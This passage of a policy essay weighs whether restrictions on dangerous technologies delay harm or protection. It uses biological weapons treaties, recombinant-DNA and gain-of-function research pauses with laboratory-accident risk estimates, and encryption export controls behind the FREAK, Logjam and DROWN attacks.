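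The results were still modest. Between 1969 and 1990 the institute developed and tested numerous vaccines and drugs, but the Food and Drug Administration approved only two, an anthrax vaccine and the antiviral ribavirin. Ribavirin was approved for a common respiratory infection that is not considered a potential weapon. The ban might have contributed to this poor record. About three-quarters of Fort Detrick had closed by mid-1971, and some of its staff and equipment could have served defensive research. The institute also inherited knowledge from the weapons program, including results from experiments in which the army exposed volunteers to Q fever and tularemia.

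Low spending and poor organisation explain more of the weakness in US biological defence than the ban does. The whole biological weapons programme cost $39 million in 1964, its most expensive year, or roughly $250 million at 2006 prices. USAMRIID's budget from 1969 to 1990 averaged about $23 million a year at the same prices. The treaty would have allowed the government to spend the savings on defence. The difficulty of getting vaccines to people also predated the ban. Okutani notes that before 1969 neither the military nor the Public Health Service, which was supposed to protect civilians, had proper arrangements for producing and stockpiling them.

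An American intelligence estimate warned in 1951 that an enemy could send contaminated letters directly to its victims, but when the anthrax letters were posted in 2001, the United States had nothing in place to reduce that danger. The country had an offensive programme for the first eighteen of those fifty years and none for the rest, so a ban made no difference to this particular gap. The attacks created the urgency that had been missing. Under the same treaty, Congress then allocated billions of dollars for vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures, the health department took on much of the medical work, and the new Department of Homeland Security watched for threats.

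Vaccines have technical limits as well. In 1957 the general in charge of the army's chemical and biological research wrote that it was logistically impossible to develop vaccines against every likely agent and have them where and when they were needed. Reviewers of USAMRIID reached much the same conclusion in 2014. According to *Military lab changed mission statement after report questioned value of its work*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, they wrote that a vaccine works only against a specific agent and takes at least weeks to protect anyone. They concluded that the era of vaccinating the armed forces against such weapons was essentially over. If they were right, the window for biological weapons will close only when doctors have something faster and more general than a traditional vaccine.

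### What the cheat gained

The record therefore gives little support to the idea that everyone lost protective technology. It better supports the idea that a country that cheated gained a lead, though a smaller one than the size of the programme suggests. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them, but its stockpiles still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified. Its bombers could have spread these over Europe or China, but the only part of the United States they could have reached was Alaska. FAS lists long-range missiles among the means of delivery, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile.

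The United States also had another way to deter an attack. Pentagon analysts had argued in 1969 that any use of biological weapons would probably lead to nuclear war, so the country gave up little by destroying its own. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in the world despite the convention, yet it never obtained the decisive advantage that Reynolds and Kopel describe. Both points count against Reynolds's later claim that a ban has to be nearly perfect. Violations would be more dangerous if nothing else could deter the use of the banned weapon.

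Secrecy did deprive other countries of some protection. FAS reports that about half the Soviet staff worked on cures and antidotes. The Soviet Union had a good record in this field. Its military scientists had developed an anthrax vaccine for livestock, and as vaccination spread between 1947 and 1960, annual livestock deaths from the disease fell from 30,500 to 3,500. Treatments for the newer weapons would have been valuable to everyone, but a government that denied having the weapons could not easily publish cures for them.

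American research on biological weapons had been helping the Soviet Union for years. Leitenberg finds that nearly every line of work in the expanded Soviet programme followed something already visible in the American one. Soviet scientists learned from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the wartime American effort, that spraying germs into the air was the best way to spread them. The Soviet military apparently also copied designs from technical reports that the Pentagon had carelessly published. Matthew Meselson, a scientist who advised the White House in 1969, observed that the United States was pioneering threats to its own security. When it stopped, it no longer gave other countries new ideas to copy.

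Biological weapons already existed in 1969, so the ban could not delay the danger from countries that had them, and it seems to have delayed protection very little. Whether it made people safer therefore depends mainly on *k*, the change in the hazard rate in the exposure formula. To the extent that the ban caused the Soviet expansion, it raised the rate. The end of the American programme lowered it, as did any government's decision not to start a programme.

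### Programmes that never began

Nobody can count the programmes that the convention prevented. Preventing the spread of biological weapons was one of the aims of American policy in 1969, and a treaty that made them illegal gave governments a reason not to develop them. But some governments had already decided against them. Britain abandoned its plans for an offensive capability in the 1950s, even though its sea trials had shown that the weapons would work and would be fairly cheap. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the convention with every absent programme, or to blame it for the whole of Biopreparat.

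The absence of major use is similarly hard to interpret. No government has fought a large biological war since the convention came into force, but none had done so in the previous 25 years either. Reynolds and Kopel themselves attribute the restraint to politics and culture. A treaty can strengthen such customs, though, and this one helped after the deception came to light, because it made the weapons programme a violation that Moscow could be pressed to admit. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders pressed Gorbachev as many as fifteen times to close the programme. They failed, but they later obtained an admission from Yeltsin. Western aid then helped to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, and outsiders could confirm that civilian work had replaced weapons work.

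The defence ministry's laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. Russia agreed in September 1992 to admit American and British visitors, but its negotiators let the talks drag on until they collapsed in 1996. Zilinskas wrote twenty years later that the institutes were as secret as they had been in Soviet times, and he worried that Putin had listed "genetic" weapons among those that countries would develop in future. At its fiftieth anniversary in 2025, the convention still had no inspection system.

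Inspection is difficult because nearly all basic research on defence could also help an attacker, and because companies and governments have secrets to protect. An inspector who finds a laboratory growing plague bacteria has to judge what the bacteria are for. Openness like USAMRIID's before 1990 makes that judgement easier. Since 2001 the United States has again made important parts of its defensive work secret, including its study of possible new weapons. Okutani expects this to increase the danger and leave fewer options for defence. The secrecy also makes it harder for a suspicious foreign government to tell American biodefence from the hidden weapons programme that the KGB once described to its scientists.

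## Pauses in biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention allows scientists to study dangerous germs for peaceful purposes, but biologists have paused some of these studies because they feared the experiments themselves. These pauses are an unusual test of the window argument because the research can create a new organism, and with it a new risk. Pausing the research can therefore delay the start of the window of vulnerability as well as its end.

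### The recombinant DNA moratorium

By 1974 biologists could join DNA from one organism to DNA from another and let bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. They used *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A harmful gene might therefore spread from a laboratory to the public in ways nobody could predict.

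In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an open letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories urged caution with other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop using it.

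They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that a pause would postpone some worthwhile experiments and might end others. Many scientists protested. Everyone still observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

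The pause would last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or had found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. To make sure the pause could end, Berg's group asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, to oversee experiments that would measure the hazards. They also called for an international meeting early the following year.

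### Containment after Asilomar

The meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, ended most of the moratorium about seven months after the letter. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. The standards would be strictest at first, and scientists would revise them as they learned more. The participants agreed on four levels of containment.

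| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and expected to be very small, as when bacteria already exchange the genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The organism is new but unlikely to cause more disease or behave differently in the wild | Access for staff only, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces fine spray |
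| Moderate | The organism might cause disease or ecological damage, as with genes from many animal viruses | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened bacteria |
| High | The damage could be severe | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Berg and colleagues put the most trust in the weakened bacteria. Researchers would use strains that could not survive outside the laboratory, so a bacterium that a careless worker took home would die. They would put the new genes on pieces of DNA that could multiply only in those strains. The participants expected this to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", and they agreed to share improved strains freely.

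The Asilomar rules still barred researchers from copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying genes for toxins, or growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that made a potentially harmful product. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* notes that these rules became the model for the NIH guidelines. Reynolds later praised those guidelines for letting research continue.

Because everyone complied, the moratorium delayed work on the dangerous organisms while work on the weakened bacteria went on. It therefore probably shortened any window of vulnerability that would have opened. It must have helped that the field was young, since the technique had no practical applications in 1975 and no company stood to lose sales. The moratorium may also have prevented nothing. The Asilomar participants recognised that many of the hazards might be smaller or less likely than they suspected. If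 so, the only benefit was reassurance, and scientists lost several months on some lines of work to get it.

### The ferret experiments

The next dispute concerned gain-of-function research, which biologists define as experiments intended to make a virus more capable. Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that this work made headlines in 2012 because two groups had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one group, at Erasmus MC in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin.

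H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread readily from person to person. Virologists use ferrets to study how influenza spreads among mammals, so the results suggested that a few mutations might allow the virus to spread readily between people. Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In early 2012 researchers voluntarily stopped such work on H5N1 for about a year.

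In this case the experiment opened the window of vulnerability by creating the virus. The researchers studied the question because nature might eventually have produced a similar virus, but the laboratories made one first. A rule that stops the experiment also stops the virus from existing, unless somebody else makes it. Premise 4 of the window argument, that a restriction delays the danger less than the protection, is therefore much weaker here than it was for nanotechnology.

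The halt came too late to have that effect, because the two groups had already made their viruses, and they went on to publish their methods. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) reported that scientists had by then published ways to give influenza viruses nearly every dangerous trait he considered, although some of the methods required skill in molecular biology. He concluded that further influenza experiments would add little to what an attacker could already look up. A later pause could still prevent accidents, but the published methods would remain available.

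### The American funding pause

On 17 October 2014 the American government stopped releasing new money for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) attributes the pause to a series of accidents at government laboratories. According to the text published by HHS, the federal health department, the pause covered projects that might reasonably be expected to make these viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. Officials also asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy.

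NIH first identified about 18 of its projects that might fall under the definition, as Lipsitch and Inglesby reported that December. Francis Collins, the NIH director, later put the total at 21 and said that 10 of them, on influenza or MERS, had received exemptions over the following years, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. That leaves 11 projects without an exemption when NIH ended the pause in 2017. Feedstuffs covered the end of the pause in *NIH lifts funding pause on gain-of-function research*.

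Several of the affected researchers were working on protection against viruses. MERS was infecting people in the Middle East, and scientists had no small animal in which to test treatments, so they were trying to adapt the virus to make mice ill. That counted as making a virus more harmful to a mammal, so the work had to stop. The virologist Kanta Subbarao questioned whether this was wise during an outbreak, KBIA (2014) reported, and Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland called it potentially the worst possible time. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, who studied influenza at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, said that the order she received to stop work even covered surveillance of flu viruses already in circulation. The policy, however, explicitly allowed scientists to test natural viruses unless the tests were likely to make the viruses more dangerous.

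By late December NIH had allowed Frieman to resume his mouse experiments, according to Clinical Leader (2014), so the pause held up his work for about two months. Because MERS was already spreading, the pause delayed only the protection against it. This is the clearest example in the episode of the harm Reynolds feared. The delay was short because the government could grant exemptions. A narrower definition, limited to changes likely to make a virus more dangerous to people, might have avoided it.

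But that line is not always easy to draw. Casagrande found that a lack of suitable animals also hampered experiments to make coronaviruses more harmful or more contagious. A good animal model would help researchers develop treatments, but it would also remove an obstacle to making a more dangerous virus.

### What the experiments contribute

During the pause, NIH paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million to assess the risks and benefits. Casagrande led the study, which ran to 1,001 pages according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised on the study's design and was to recommend how the government should judge future proposals, according to a draft report (NSABB 2016).

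Casagrande's team found that the benefits varied greatly among kinds of experiment. Making influenza viruses grow faster was essential for producing enough vaccine, and in the near term nothing else could improve production. Adapting coronaviruses to animals was essential for studying the diseases and for the later stages of developing treatments. Scientists also had to breed viruses that resisted a new drug, because regulators needed to know how easily resistance would arise.

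The case for making animal flu viruses more contagious was weaker. These experiments identify mutations that health officials can look for in wild viruses, which helps them decide which strains to make vaccines for in advance. Casagrande judged that other kinds of data contributed more to these decisions, but that the experiments were particularly helpful when a virus had just emerged.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, of the UPMC Center for Health Security, doubted even that, arguing in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes. The H5N1 mutations from the two famous experiments did not reliably have the same effect even in other H5N1 viruses. A mutation called E627K, which officials treat as a warning sign, caused alarm when it turned up in some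 samples during the 2009 influenza pandemic, but it did not make the virus more contagious or more harmful.

The 2009 pandemic strain spread around the world without the E627K mutation. Officials who relied on that mutation might have dismissed the strain and watched others instead. According to an article in Scientific American, nobody had ever identified a strain as risky before it caused a pandemic. Defenders of the research could reply that an unreliable method can still be useful, and scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did take such mutations into account when they decided to send teams to Cambodia. But Lipsitch and Inglesby found no evidence that doing so improved these decisions.

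They also argued that funds spent on making viruses more contagious could go instead to surveillance, vaccines, treatments or safer studies of how influenza spreads, so the dangerous experiments should be judged by how much more they achieve than the alternatives. Casagrande's team reviewed many alternatives. Some used computer models or isolated parts of a virus, which cannot infect anyone, and others used weakened viruses. Comparing research programmes this way is fair, but it assumes that the money would go to the alternatives, and a virologist who loses a grant will not necessarily start developing vaccines.

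### The chance of an accident

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread. American laboratories that handled dangerous agents had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in about 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of at least 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory. In simple models, an infection with a contagious new influenza virus had a 5 to 60 per cent chance of spreading around the world. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance that a laboratory would start a pandemic in any given year.

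They then assumed that the pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of humanity and kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected, and arrived at an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. They put the smallest possible pandemic at 2 million deaths, which looks like a slip, since their own figures imply about 17 million. The expected toll of 2,000 is consistent with the larger number.

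They listed several of the calculation's obvious weaknesses. Laboratories that do this work often have better containment than an ordinary level 3 laboratory, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other levels, so the true rate at level 3 must be higher. A second set of records, from the government's own infectious-disease laboratories, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one for every hundred people working full time for a year.

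Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* with a calculation for his own laboratory. Because none of the reported American infections involved a virus, he started from a rate of less than one infection for every 70,000 people with access to such laboratories for a year, then reduced the risk at each of six further steps. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed all six reductions in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

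| Step | Fouchier divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | The figure is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | about 3 | Past infection rates already reflect vaccination for many germs |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Past rates partly reflect prompt treatment too |
| Vaccinated and treated staff shed less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more likely, and only if someone notices the infection |
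| Quarantine | 100 | No data support it, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The researchers had said that ferrets indicate the danger to people |

Together the six steps reduce the risk by a factor of nearly three million. Fouchier concluded that, with ten people in the laboratory, an infection would spread to anyone else less than once in 33 billion years. He noted that the Earth is about 5 billion years old and called the risk negligible.

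The starting point is less certain than it looks. If nobody has seen a viral infection in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15 per cent a year at the 95 per cent confidence level, not far below the 0.2 per cent that Fouchier rejected. His count of 70,000 also includes everyone with permission to enter, however little time they spent inside.

The greater problem is that three of the steps (drugs, reduced shedding and quarantine) depend largely on someone noticing the exposure. Fouchier multiplies them to get a factor of 50,000. If one infection in a hundred goes unnoticed, the three steps can reduce the risk by a factor of only about 100, because the unnoticed infections remain. The estimated risk for his laboratory then rises from once in 33 billion years to about once in 66 million. If half of all infections go unnoticed, it rises to roughly once in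 1.3 million years. That is not an extreme assumption, since reviewers of past laboratory infections could not find a direct cause for most of them.

Cabinets and quarantine also don't help when staff mistakenly let a virus out of the building. In three accidents at CDC laboratories that came to light in 2014, staff moved material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless or free of a dangerous virus. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019) similarly objects that Fouchier writes mostly about mechanical systems, although people cause a high percentage of incidents.

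He also left out theft. Casagrande's team calculated that if someone used stolen material to secretly infect one member of the public every 50 to 200 years, this would add as much risk as accidental infections do. The victim would not know to report the exposure, and nobody would be watching for symptoms.

Gryphon's assessment of accidents was mostly comparative, because nobody had good data on how often people make mistakes in biological laboratories. Casagrande concluded that a flu virus that was as contagious as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 per cent of those infected would be more dangerous than any natural strain. Every other combination of traits was less dangerous than the 1918 pandemic virus. Making bird flu more contagious greatly increased the risk, since the natural virus spreads too poorly between people to cause a pandemic.

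The full report did contain one absolute estimate, which Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation examined in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015). According to Klotz, Gryphon knew of no infections in 100 influenza laboratories over twenty years. If three had gone undetected, the 100 laboratories together would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years, which is a yearly chance of between 1 in 75,000 and 1 in 500,000 for a single laboratory.

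Most of those laboratories worked on ordinary seasonal flu with modest precautions. Klotz applied Gryphon's figures to contagious bird flu in a stricter laboratory and got a chance of about 1 in 5.6 million a year of a pandemic. If a pandemic killed 90 million people, that was still an expected 16 deaths for each laboratory-year, and he said no ethics board would approve a study with that expected toll. He also thought the true risk might be 50 times higher, because Gryphon assumed that only 2 per cent of infected workers would start even a local outbreak.

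### Applying the exposure formula

The exposure formula can combine the two disputes. Fouchier notes that natural influenza pandemics have come about every thirty years, so let the hazard rate *h* be 1/30. Let *L* be the number of years until there is adequate protection against them, and *q* the chance that one laboratory starts a pandemic in one year. Klotz assumed ten laboratories working for ten years, which makes *n* = 100 laboratory-years. If the work goes ahead, the chance of a pandemic before protection arrives is

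P = 1 − e^(−(hL + nq))

If the government bans the work and protection arrives *b* years later as a result, it is

P′ = 1 − e^(−h(L + b))

The two are equal at the break-even delay, *b* = *nq*/*h*. A ban that delays protection by less than this makes a pandemic less likely.

| Estimate | Yearly chance for one laboratory | Chance over 100 laboratory-years | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 0.1% | 9.5% | 3 years |
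| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 0.01% | 1% | about 4 months |
| Gryphon, if three infections went unnoticed | 1 in 75,000 to 1 in 500,000 | 0.13% to 0.02% | 2 weeks to 2 days |
| Klotz, bird flu in a strict laboratory | 1 in 5.6 million | 0.002% | about 5 hours |
| Fouchier, his own laboratory | 1 in 33 billion | 0.0000003% | about 3 seconds |

Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that the experiments bring protection no closer. If they are right, *b* is zero and the ban is safer on every line of the table, because no laboratory is perfectly safe. If the experiments bring protection a month closer, the ban is safer on both of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures and more dangerous on all the others. So if the critics are even slightly wrong about the benefits, the verdict depends on the accident rate, because estimates of that rate differ by a factor of more than three million.

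The number of deaths matters less than either. If a laboratory virus would kill ten times as many people as a natural pandemic, each break-even delay becomes ten times as long, and Fouchier's rises from three seconds to 30. Estimates of the accident rate differ by far too much for a tenfold change to settle the disagreement.

Fouchier's figure is too low to rely on, for the reasons above, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's is probably too high for a laboratory as careful as his. A figure between the two gives a break-even delay of hours to a few months. Experiments that make bird flu more contagious might not bring protection forward by even that much, given how little their results have improved predictions so far. Developing faster-growing vaccine strains and mice that can catch MERS plausibly would, with less risk of a pandemic. The 2014 pause was most defensible for the few projects that made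 bird flu more contagious, and it did the most harm where it also covered the vaccine and MERS work.

The figures also depend on a ban stopping the work. The American pause withheld only federal funding, and Fouchier also had European funding. He wanted the research to resume only in laboratories with safeguards like his. Lipsitch and Inglesby warned of the risks of such work spreading to countries with looser standards. A pause that drove the experiments to those countries would raise *q* instead of eliminating it.

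## Export controls on encryption

Until 2000, companies needed the US government's permission to sell strong encryption abroad, so many foreign customers got a deliberately weak version. This rule restricted a means of protection, whereas the biological restrictions applied to dangerous organisms. Such a rule can delay when a window closes but not when it opens, because it does nothing to stop people from intercepting messages. The window argument should therefore hold for this restriction if it holds for any.

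### Keys and key lengths

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and engineers measure its length in bits, or binary digits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so the work of an attacker who has to try them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In *DROWN*, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) used $400 graphics cards that could each test about 515 million such keys a second. At that speed, one card would get through every 40-bit key in 36 minutes and every 56-bit key in a little over four years. A 128-bit key would take it more than a trillion times the age of the universe.

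A browser and a website that have never been in contact first have to agree on a key. One method, RSA, relies on a very large number that the website publishes. The number is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who works out the primes can impersonate the site. Finding them is much easier than trying every possibility, so RSA keys have to be far longer than ordinary keys. A 512-bit RSA key, a number of about 155 digits, is much weaker than an ordinary 128-bit key. Researchers first broke a 512-bit RSA key in 1999.

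### Why the government wanted weak exports

American law treated encryption as a munition. This made some sense before the 1970s, when the most advanced methods were secret and served mainly soldiers, diplomats and spies. Until 1983 every export of an encryption product needed its own licence from the State Department. The department could take as long as it liked, and no court could review its decision.

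By the 1990s ordinary businesses wanted encryption too. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, identified two main purposes of the remaining controls. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, because it would stop American intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages. The other was to let the government see and influence what companies were developing, since companies had to explain their products to get a licence.

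The government was also trying to hold off a danger. Strong encryption protects banks from thieves, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, saw that it could equally protect a hostile army or a terrorist group. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read messages would decline in the long run, and wanted to delay the loss.

### The limits and their removal

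Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, mass-market programs qualified for easier export if they used certain 40-bit encryption methods. They could exchange keys with RSA only if the RSA key was no longer than 512 bits. The software company also had to make sure that customers could not alter the encryption.

The rules allowed products designed only for banking to use keys of any length, and the foreign branches of American companies could usually get licences for strong encryption. The government did not limit imports. These exceptions protected many of the most valuable messages, but did not help foreign hospitals or ordinary people writing letters.

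Someone determined to hide from the NSA could get around the export controls. The two methods approved for 40-bit export, RC2 and RC4, were trade secrets, but both had already appeared on the internet, and a capable programmer abroad could have used them with longer keys. The controls therefore mainly weakened the encryption of people who used whatever came with their software. These people probably included some careless criminals and officials of interest to the NSA, but far more people of no interest to it.

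The Council's committee recommended relaxing the rules. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the committee wanted products using DES, a common 56-bit encryption method, to be easy to export, and wanted the limit to rise as technology improved. The committee warned that foreign companies would otherwise meet the demand that American companies could not.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government relaxed the controls in stages. In late 1996 the president transferred control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department and eased the rules for products with "key recovery", which lets an authorised third party obtain the key. In 1998 the administration relaxed the controls on 56-bit products and retreated from its demands for key recovery. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption products with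 keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, except in countries it linked to terrorism. The European Union abolished controls on encryption trade between its members in 2000, and the United States then did the same for exports to those countries and several others, according to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019).

### How the weak modes survived

A browser and a web server agree on an encryption method through a protocol, originally called SSL and later TLS. The browser lists the methods it supports, and the server chooses one. In the 1990s the protocol's designers included weak "export" modes to comply with American law. Nobody needed these modes after 2000. The next version of TLS dropped them, and the main browsers eventually stopped offering them.

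But programmers left the old code in the software libraries that browsers and servers depend on, and many servers kept accepting the export modes to support old browsers. This looked harmless because two up-to-date machines were supposed to choose the strongest method they shared. In 2015 and 2016, researchers found three ways to defeat or bypass that choice.

In *A Messy State of the Union*, Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) tested eight TLS libraries, including one of their own, by leaving out messages, repeating them or sending them in the wrong order. Six of the libraries had serious flaws. In an attack the researchers called FREAK, someone who controlled the network between a browser and a website could use one of these flaws to make the browser accept a 512-bit export key it had not asked for. The researchers and their colleagues broke such keys within hours on rented computers,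 and a server might use the same key for days.

The researchers announced FREAK on 3 March 2015. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found by scanning the internet that 26.3 per cent of all servers for HTTPS, the secure form of the web, still accepted export keys on that day. Among servers with certificates that browsers trust, the share was 36.7 per cent. Most mobile browsers and a majority of desktop browsers had the flaw. The Australian state of New South Wales was due to start an online election in less than two weeks. Its voting system relied on an outside server that accepted export keys, and *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) explains that an attacker could have used that server to compromise the system.

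The second study, Logjam, examined Diffie-Hellman, another method for two machines to agree on a key, which uses a large prime number. The export rules had limited this prime to 512 bits. This time the fault lay in TLS itself, because the server's signed reply did not show whether the server had chosen an export mode. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) exploited the fact that most of the computation needed to break a connection depends only on the prime. Two primes accounted for 92 per cent of the vulnerable sites among the million most popular domains. After a week of computation on each prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about 70 seconds.

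DROWN, the third attack, used SSLv2, an old version of the protocol. Up-to-date browsers no longer supported it, so administrators saw little harm in leaving it on. Aviram and colleagues showed that an attacker could record modern, strongly encrypted connections and then send thousands of queries to an SSLv2 server that held the same private key. The server's replies, encrypted with weak 40-bit keys, revealed enough to decrypt about one in a thousand of the recorded connections. The computation took less than eight hours and cost $440.

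Only 17 per cent of HTTPS servers supported SSLv2, but twice as many were vulnerable. The other vulnerable servers used the same key as another machine, such as a mail server, that supported SSLv2.

| Attack | What the export rules had weakened | Share affected | Time since the rules were relaxed in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | RSA keys of 512 bits | 26.3% of all HTTPS servers | 15 years |
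| Logjam, March 2015 scans | Diffie-Hellman primes of 512 bits | 8.4% of HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains | 15 years |
| DROWN, early 2016 | Ordinary keys of 40 bits | 33% of all HTTPS servers | 16 years |

The 40-bit arrangement for mass-market software lasted about eight years, and its after-effects lasted roughly twice as long. A biologist can restart an experiment on the day a moratorium ends, but a weak encryption mode that millions of servers accept disappears only when each administrator turns it off, and few had a reason to do so until 2015.

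The attacks also became easier while the weak modes remained in place. Breaking a 512-bit RSA key was a research achievement in 1999, but in 2015 it took only a few hours on rented machines. The hazard rate in the exposure formula therefore rises with time.

The export rules were not meant to weaken Americans' encryption, but Americans were exposed too. LWN pointed out that FREAK affected the NSA's own website. A week after FREAK was announced, the sites that still accepted export keys included those of the United States Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the University of Michigan, whose computer scientists were running the scans for vulnerable sites.

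Many other administrators had acted quickly. Researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that fewer than 10 per cent of HTTPS servers were still vulnerable after a week, according to Help Net Security's *Search for vulnerable servers unearths weak, thousands-times repeated RSA keys*. The share measured by Durumeric and colleagues fell more slowly, to 11.8 per cent. Visitors can hardly have needed the export modes if so many servers could drop them within days; the modes had survived because nobody had got round to removing them.

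### If there had been no controls

The export controls were a cause of all three attacks, though each attack also depended on other weaknesses. FREAK needed a bug in the browser, Logjam a mistake in the design of TLS, and DROWN an obsolete protocol and reused keys. But without the export modes, attackers could not have used FREAK or Logjam to force weak keys on anyone, and the general form of DROWN would have been impractical. A quicker form of DROWN relied on a bug that came from the code for handling export keys in OpenSSL, a widely used library.

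Export controls were probably a small part of what left people exposed. In March 2015 Adrian and colleagues found HTTPS on only 539,000 of the million most popular domains. The other 461,000 had no secure connection for an attacker to break. Logjam affected about 45,000 sites, roughly a tenth as many. DROWN affected about 152,000 popular domains early the next year, when some 389,000 still had no HTTPS. The comparison slightly understates the harm from the controls, because sites that handled passwords or payments were more likely to have HTTPS, and their visitors were relying on it.

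Convenience and hardware limits also weakened protection. Some organisations put one key on many machines because it was simpler and worked better with the hardware they had bought to speed up encryption. Slow computers gave designers a reason to choose short keys even where the law allowed long ones. If the government had never limited exports, many products of the 1990s might have used 56-bit DES, which was already common. By 2016, a thousand $400 graphics cards could have tried every 56-bit key in less than two days. Even so, 56-bit keys would have been much stronger than 40-bit keys, which a single card could search in 36 minutes.

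Poor design would have caused trouble even without export controls. Researchers found simple attacks on the first two versions of SSL almost immediately. Two of them predicted in 1996 that the weaknesses of SSLv2 would stop mattering once servers no longer accepted it, but twenty years later about 6 million HTTPS servers still accepted it. Beurdouche and colleagues found flaws unrelated to export modes. One let an attacker impersonate any website to programs that used Java's TLS library, by skipping the messages that should have proved the site's identity.

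Even Diffie-Hellman primes of 1,024 bits, twice the export limit, gave less protection than people thought, because so many servers shared the same few. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a government could afford the computation needed to break one such prime, and could then eavesdrop on 18 per cent of popular HTTPS sites. That weakness is serious, but only a few wealthy governments could exploit it, whereas anyone with access to a university's computers could break the 512-bit primes.

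### What the intelligence was worth

The public has no good way to judge what the NSA gained from weak foreign encryption. An agency that reveals which messages it has read warns its targets to change their methods, so a government is unlikely to publish the strongest evidence for the controls. The National Research Council committee took the intelligence agencies' needs seriously, but it also found that many vital national interests depended on protecting information, and it favoured relaxing the controls.

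Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, give some idea of what the agency could do without the controls. Adrian and colleagues concluded from them that the NSA's attacks on virtual private networks, which encrypt traffic between a user and a distant network, were consistent with its having broken a common 1,024-bit prime. The documents do not prove that it had. If the NSA did break the prime, it still read a good deal of encrypted traffic after the controls ended, and the controls deserve less credit for what it learned in the 1990s.

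Suppose the controls did the same net good in each of the eight years from 1992 to 2000, after subtracting the harm to users in those years. The weak modes then left people exposed for another fifteen years. If the harm in each of those later years was more than 8/15 (about 53 per cent) of the yearly good, the controls did more harm than good overall. Nobody knows either figure. The later harm may have been close to zero, since the researchers who discovered DROWN had no reason to think that anyone had used it before them. But officials who considered only the first eight years would have overlooked most of the period in which the controls could do harm.

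### The British order to Apple

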